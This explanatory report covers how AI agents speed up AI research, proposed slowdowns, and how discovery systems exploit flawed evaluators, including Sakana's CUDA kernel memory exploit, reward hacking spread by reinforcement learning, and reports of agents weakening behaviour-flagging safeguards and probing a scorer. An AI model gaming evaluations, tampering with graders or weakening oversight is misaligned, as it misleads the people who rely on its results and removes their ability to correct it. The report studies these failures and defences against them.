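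The figures also don't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going. They count tasks, not time saved, and a failed attempt can cost a researcher time to check and redo. More importantly, the parts of a project that agents can't speed up limit the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, expresses this as a formula:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If agents instantly did the work that takes up 46% of research time, research would be only 1.85 times as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. If agents made 90% of the work ten times faster, research would be about 5.3 times as fast overall.

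In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agent activity suggest, because the least automatable tasks become the bottlenecks. The company announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still chose the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

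### The case for a sharp acceleration

People who expect AI research to speed up dramatically point to how quickly agents are improving. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024, its best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could handle 12-hour tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

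Before each release, Anthropic also gives its models the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

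In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

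Anthropic argues that agents may not need brilliant ideas to advance AI, because most progress in the field is incremental. Developers scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. The long series of records in the nanoGPT contest is an example. Even if people kept making the main decisions, each could direct much more work.

The number of agents could also grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

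### What could limit it

Hundreds of thousands of agents would still have to share the laboratory's processors. An agent can write a new training algorithm in minutes, but testing it requires training a model. POISE needed a full training run for each of its 64 algorithms, and ASI-Evolve tested only five of its 105 successful designs at 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

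Human attention is another limit. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review has become a bottleneck.

Agents also remain weaker at judging which experiments are worth running. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

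Progress could also level off, as it did for two of the three models in the Stanford search. POISE found its best algorithm in the fourth generation and didn't improve on it in later ones. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures. If they are right, searching for variations on existing designs, as ASI-Evolve does, won't be enough. Anthropic considers a plateau unlikely because progress hasn't yet slowed on any of the abilities it measures.

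The disagreement is about how much of AI progress depends on work that agents already do well. There is strong evidence that agents speed up coding and well-specified experiments. The evidence about the overall pace of AI progress is much weaker, partly because most of it comes from companies that sell these agents and measure what is easy to count, such as code and completed tasks.

### Keeping people informed and in control

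As agents do more of the research, people may understand less of it. POISE's doubtful explanation of its own success is a small example. Checking thousands of changes a day is much harder than checking one formula. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic's larger concern is that the rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Agents that can edit safeguards could also weaken them. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report in October, two internal coding agents had weakened protections meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

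OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced two steps to slow the company's work. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This delays the feedback loop in which each new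 model helps build a better one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of both steps. Lifland reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The rest of the company's research continues during those six weeks. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days.

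| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the transition, and the longer one also assumes that it covers every small improvement to a model, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

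Restricting one model may slow research only a little. In August, after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model, the computing it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of that drop.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which could help settle such questions.

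Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a six-week waiting period very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

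## How discovery systems exploit flaws in their scores

A self-improvement loop works only if the improvements are real, and in most discovery systems the main evidence for an improvement is a higher score. That score can mislead in three ways:

- A lucky winner is an honest candidate whose measured score happened to come out too high.
- An exploit is a candidate that scores well because the evaluator fails to check something. AlphaEvolve found several such loopholes in mathematical evaluators. The future-token leak in the Stanford experiments also worked this way.
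- Interference means that an agent tampers with the evaluation, for example by editing the grading code or copying answers from the grader's files.

Exploits and interference are both reward hacking. A lucky winner contains nothing suspicious, so reading its code won't reveal the problem.

### Lucky winners

Suppose a system tests 1,000 changes to a training method, none of which has any real effect, and keeps the one with the highest measured accuracy. Each measurement varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If this noise is normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 measurements is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected change typically appears to improve accuracy by about 1.6 points.

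| Useless changes tested | Average apparent gain of the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |

Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. Retesting the winner on fresh data removes the bias, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. A single retest is still noisy, but the average of 25 independent retests has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

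Testing all 1,000 changes 25 times would take 25,000 tests, and the best average would still be about 0.3 points too high. Testing each change once and then retesting only the top ten, 25 times each, would take only 1,250 tests, and the best of the new averages would be about 0.15 points too high. Testing the winner again on another set of fresh data removes the remaining bias.

Repeated runs on the same test questions are less useful. They average out random differences between runs, such as the order of the training data, but a change that happens to suit those questions will do well every time.

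In practice, some changes do work. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best candidate's measured gain overstates its real one. On a fresh set of test data, the expected overstatement is:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. If the real effects in the example also had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, h² would be one half and σ about 0.71. The winner would appear to gain about 2.3 points, but only half of that gain would be real. So it makes sense to pick the candidate with the best score, but not to report that score as its gain. This probably helps explain why ASI-Evolve's best model design gained much less on held-out benchmarks than on those that guided the search.

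The same paper shows that accepting only apparent improvements can make the bias worse. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by 0.5 points, and the noise is also 0.5 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 0.26 points in those cases. If most of a system's proposals are harmful, it can get steadily worse even though every change it accepts appears to improve accuracy.

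Exact evaluators don't have this problem. A cap set with 512 points has 512 points however often someone counts them.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known exploit in a discovery system came from Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system that translates operations written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming graphics processors. An evolutionary search then tries to make the kernels faster. Each prompt shows the model up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The evaluator checks each new kernel's output against PyTorch's and measures its speed.

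The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x". The system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, but the median speed-up on those 186 tasks was 1.52 times. Some kernels were at least 50 times as fast.

A Twitter user then tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how such an exploit can work. The evaluator runs the original PyTorch code, which leaves the correct output in memory. If the new kernel does nothing, it runs very fast, and an evaluator that looks for its output in the same place finds the old answer and marks the kernel as correct.

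Sakana apologised within days. Its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says the system avoided the check "in a number of cases" and could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The amended report says the memory exploit affected "a small percentage of cases" but gives no figure. It also says the researchers had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploits, so these checks were not enough.

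For the company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Other tasks compared the kernels with needlessly slow PyTorch code, so even a kernel that exploited no flaw could get a misleading score.

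A few false results are enough to cause a drop of this size. If 96 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the original and four falsely appear to be 50 times as fast, the average speedup is 3.4 times, while the median is still 1.5. Sakana's original median was therefore probably less distorted than its largest reported speedups.

The new benchmark tests each kernel with varied inputs and starting states and measures its speed in several ways. Under these conditions, the system still made some operations up to 2.5 times as fast. The Stanford laboratory warns, however, that new exploits appear after developers fix the known ones and are often harder to detect.

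### How an exploit spreads through a pool

An evolutionary search builds on the highest-scoring programs, so an exploit can quickly spread to many new programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an NEC system that keeps five islands of at most five programs each. Vesper draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so if that program uses an exploit, it would be the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates. After every 50 candidates, Vesper also copies leading programs to neighbouring islands.

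An exploit spreads in the same way as a good valid program. A better program eventually replaces the valid one, but no valid program can replace an exploit with an impossible score. Vesper's test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square, where the best known sum of the radii is about 2.636. In some runs, the highest score was above 10 billion.

Vesper can use a second agent to catch candidates that exploit the evaluator instead of addressing the problem. The agent reads each candidate's code after the evaluator scores it. If the agent flags a candidate as an exploit, the search can't use it as a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper with and without this check, using the same budget of 40 million tokens and two runs per setting.

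| Model writing the programs | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with access to past attempts | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with access to past attempts | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The check kept out the impossible scores but didn't lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the larger model's results, a claim these scores don't support. The check also uses tokens, so the larger model tested about a quarter fewer candidates with it. With only two runs per setting, the differences could be due to chance. Still, the search found excellent packings even with exploits in the pool, so the exploits evidently did less damage here than one might expect.

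For the runs without the check, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 afterwards. An evaluator could reject impossible scores automatically. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to 2.88. Testing for this limit takes almost no compute, but it would miss an exploit that scored a believable 2.64. A second agent might catch that kind of exploit.

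Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but their evidence comes from only two models and one problem. One of the two, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, did all the checking, including of its own programs, and flagged none of those. Still, its highest scores were believable even in the runs without the check, so it doesn't seem to have produced the most blatant exploits.

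### How training makes exploits habitual

Developers can delete an exploit from a pool of candidates, but reinforcement learning also changes the model that wrote it. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 10, and the 10 comes from an exploit. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 1.72 and the two honest solutions −0.49 each, so the model becomes more likely to use the exploit and less likely to solve the problem honestly. If all four attempts later use the exploit and score 10, their advantages are all zero, so the scores no longer push the model back towards honest solutions.

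Models that learn to cheat on one kind of task can also cheat on others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two models for cheating on programming tasks. They then gave the models different tasks, whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. They cheated 52% and 13% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning on programming, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. The behavior that training rewards therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

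*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Both come from the same base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning.

The figures come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts, such as inventing an intermediate result or changing the code that measured performance.

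Ulurmak and Kurban call the comparison "suggestive evidence" from one model family and advise reporting the absolute rates along with any ratio. The ratio is about 23 but very uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the rates are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. The survey also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, which these figures do.

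Thaman points out that the two models' training differed in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The benchmark's results for individual task types are also hard to interpret, because they include rates as low as 0.4%, but with ten instances of six steps each, even one exploit would give 1.7%.

Exploits were also more common in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, even though their training included reinforcement learning. Developers can apparently use reinforcement learning without making exploits common, at least on tasks of this difficulty.

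All 13 models hacked their rewards more often on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The shortcuts were the same, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. This is a bad sign for discovery systems, because beating a record is much harder than solving a task with a known solution. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that reward hacking was about ten times more frequent on open-ended research tasks than on kernel tasks.

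Agents may also investigate the evaluation itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed to do so mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

### What each defence catches

| Defence | Lucky winner | Exploit | Interference |
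| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked evaluation code | No | No | Mostly |
| Hidden data | Yes, if used only once | Only if it depends on the visible tests | Only if the agent can't reach the data |
| Independent rerun | Yes, with fresh data | Only with a different evaluator | Yes, on a clean machine |
| Expert review | Sometimes | Often, if the expert reads the code | Often, if the expert sees the full logs |
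| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes, if the agent can't alter the proof checker |

Locking the evaluation code means keeping it where the agent can't change it and preferably can't read it. Many benchmarks are poorly protected against cheating. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) when given only the task description.

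Thaman tested a combination of protections that limited which files the agents could reach, prevented them from altering the evaluation, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). These protections are worth having, but they aren't enough for a long search. At the reduced rate, a search with 25,600 rollouts, like TTT-Discover's, would include about 200 exploits and would favour any that scored well.

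Locking the evaluator's code also doesn't fix its flaws. AlphaEvolve's programs didn't need to change the evaluators to exploit their loopholes, and locking the files would probably not have stopped the AI CUDA Engineer either.

Testing on hidden data catches candidates that fit the visible tests too closely, as the hidden splits in Scientist World did for a small share of runs. It does little against an exploit that works on any input, such as a kernel that reads its answer from memory instead of computing it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests helped very little in detecting cheating on programming problems, while a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

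The data also has to stay hidden from the search. If a system receives a score on the hidden data in every round and keeps the best candidate, the winner's curse returns. But outsiders can't inspect a private test for mistakes, as Ulurmak and Kurban note.

An independent rerun can expose invented results, like those in some of The AI Scientist's papers, and candidates that scored well only by chance. It's most useful when someone else writes the evaluator, since reusing the original evaluator would repeat its mistakes. Reruns are expensive when each one requires a laboratory experiment or a large training run.

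Expert reviewers can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an implausible speed-up or a program that solves the wrong problem. But reading a finished paper is not enough, and reading code takes time. Sakana published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 2,800 hours. Experts can focus on the winning candidates of an evolutionary search, but in reinforcement learning, every rollout's reward can affect the model.

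Language models can review far more candidates, though less reliably. The follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer used three model-based checks for ordinary coding errors, and they were right 73–82% of the time on small test sets. If 10 of 1,000 candidates were exploits, a check that was 80% accurate on both exploits and legitimate candidates would typically catch eight exploits and wrongly reject 198 legitimate candidates. The two exploits it missed could still have the highest scores and dominate the search. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but in Thaman's benchmark, 28% of the exploits by models that show their reasoning came without any explicit justification.

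A formal proof offers the strongest protection where one is possible, because it covers every case, including those that tests would miss. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A proof that a kernel always gives the correct output would have ruled out Sakana's memory exploit, but someone would still have to measure the kernel's speed on a real processor. Researchers also need experiments to find out whether a drug works in patients, and a drug can do well in an experiment by chance.
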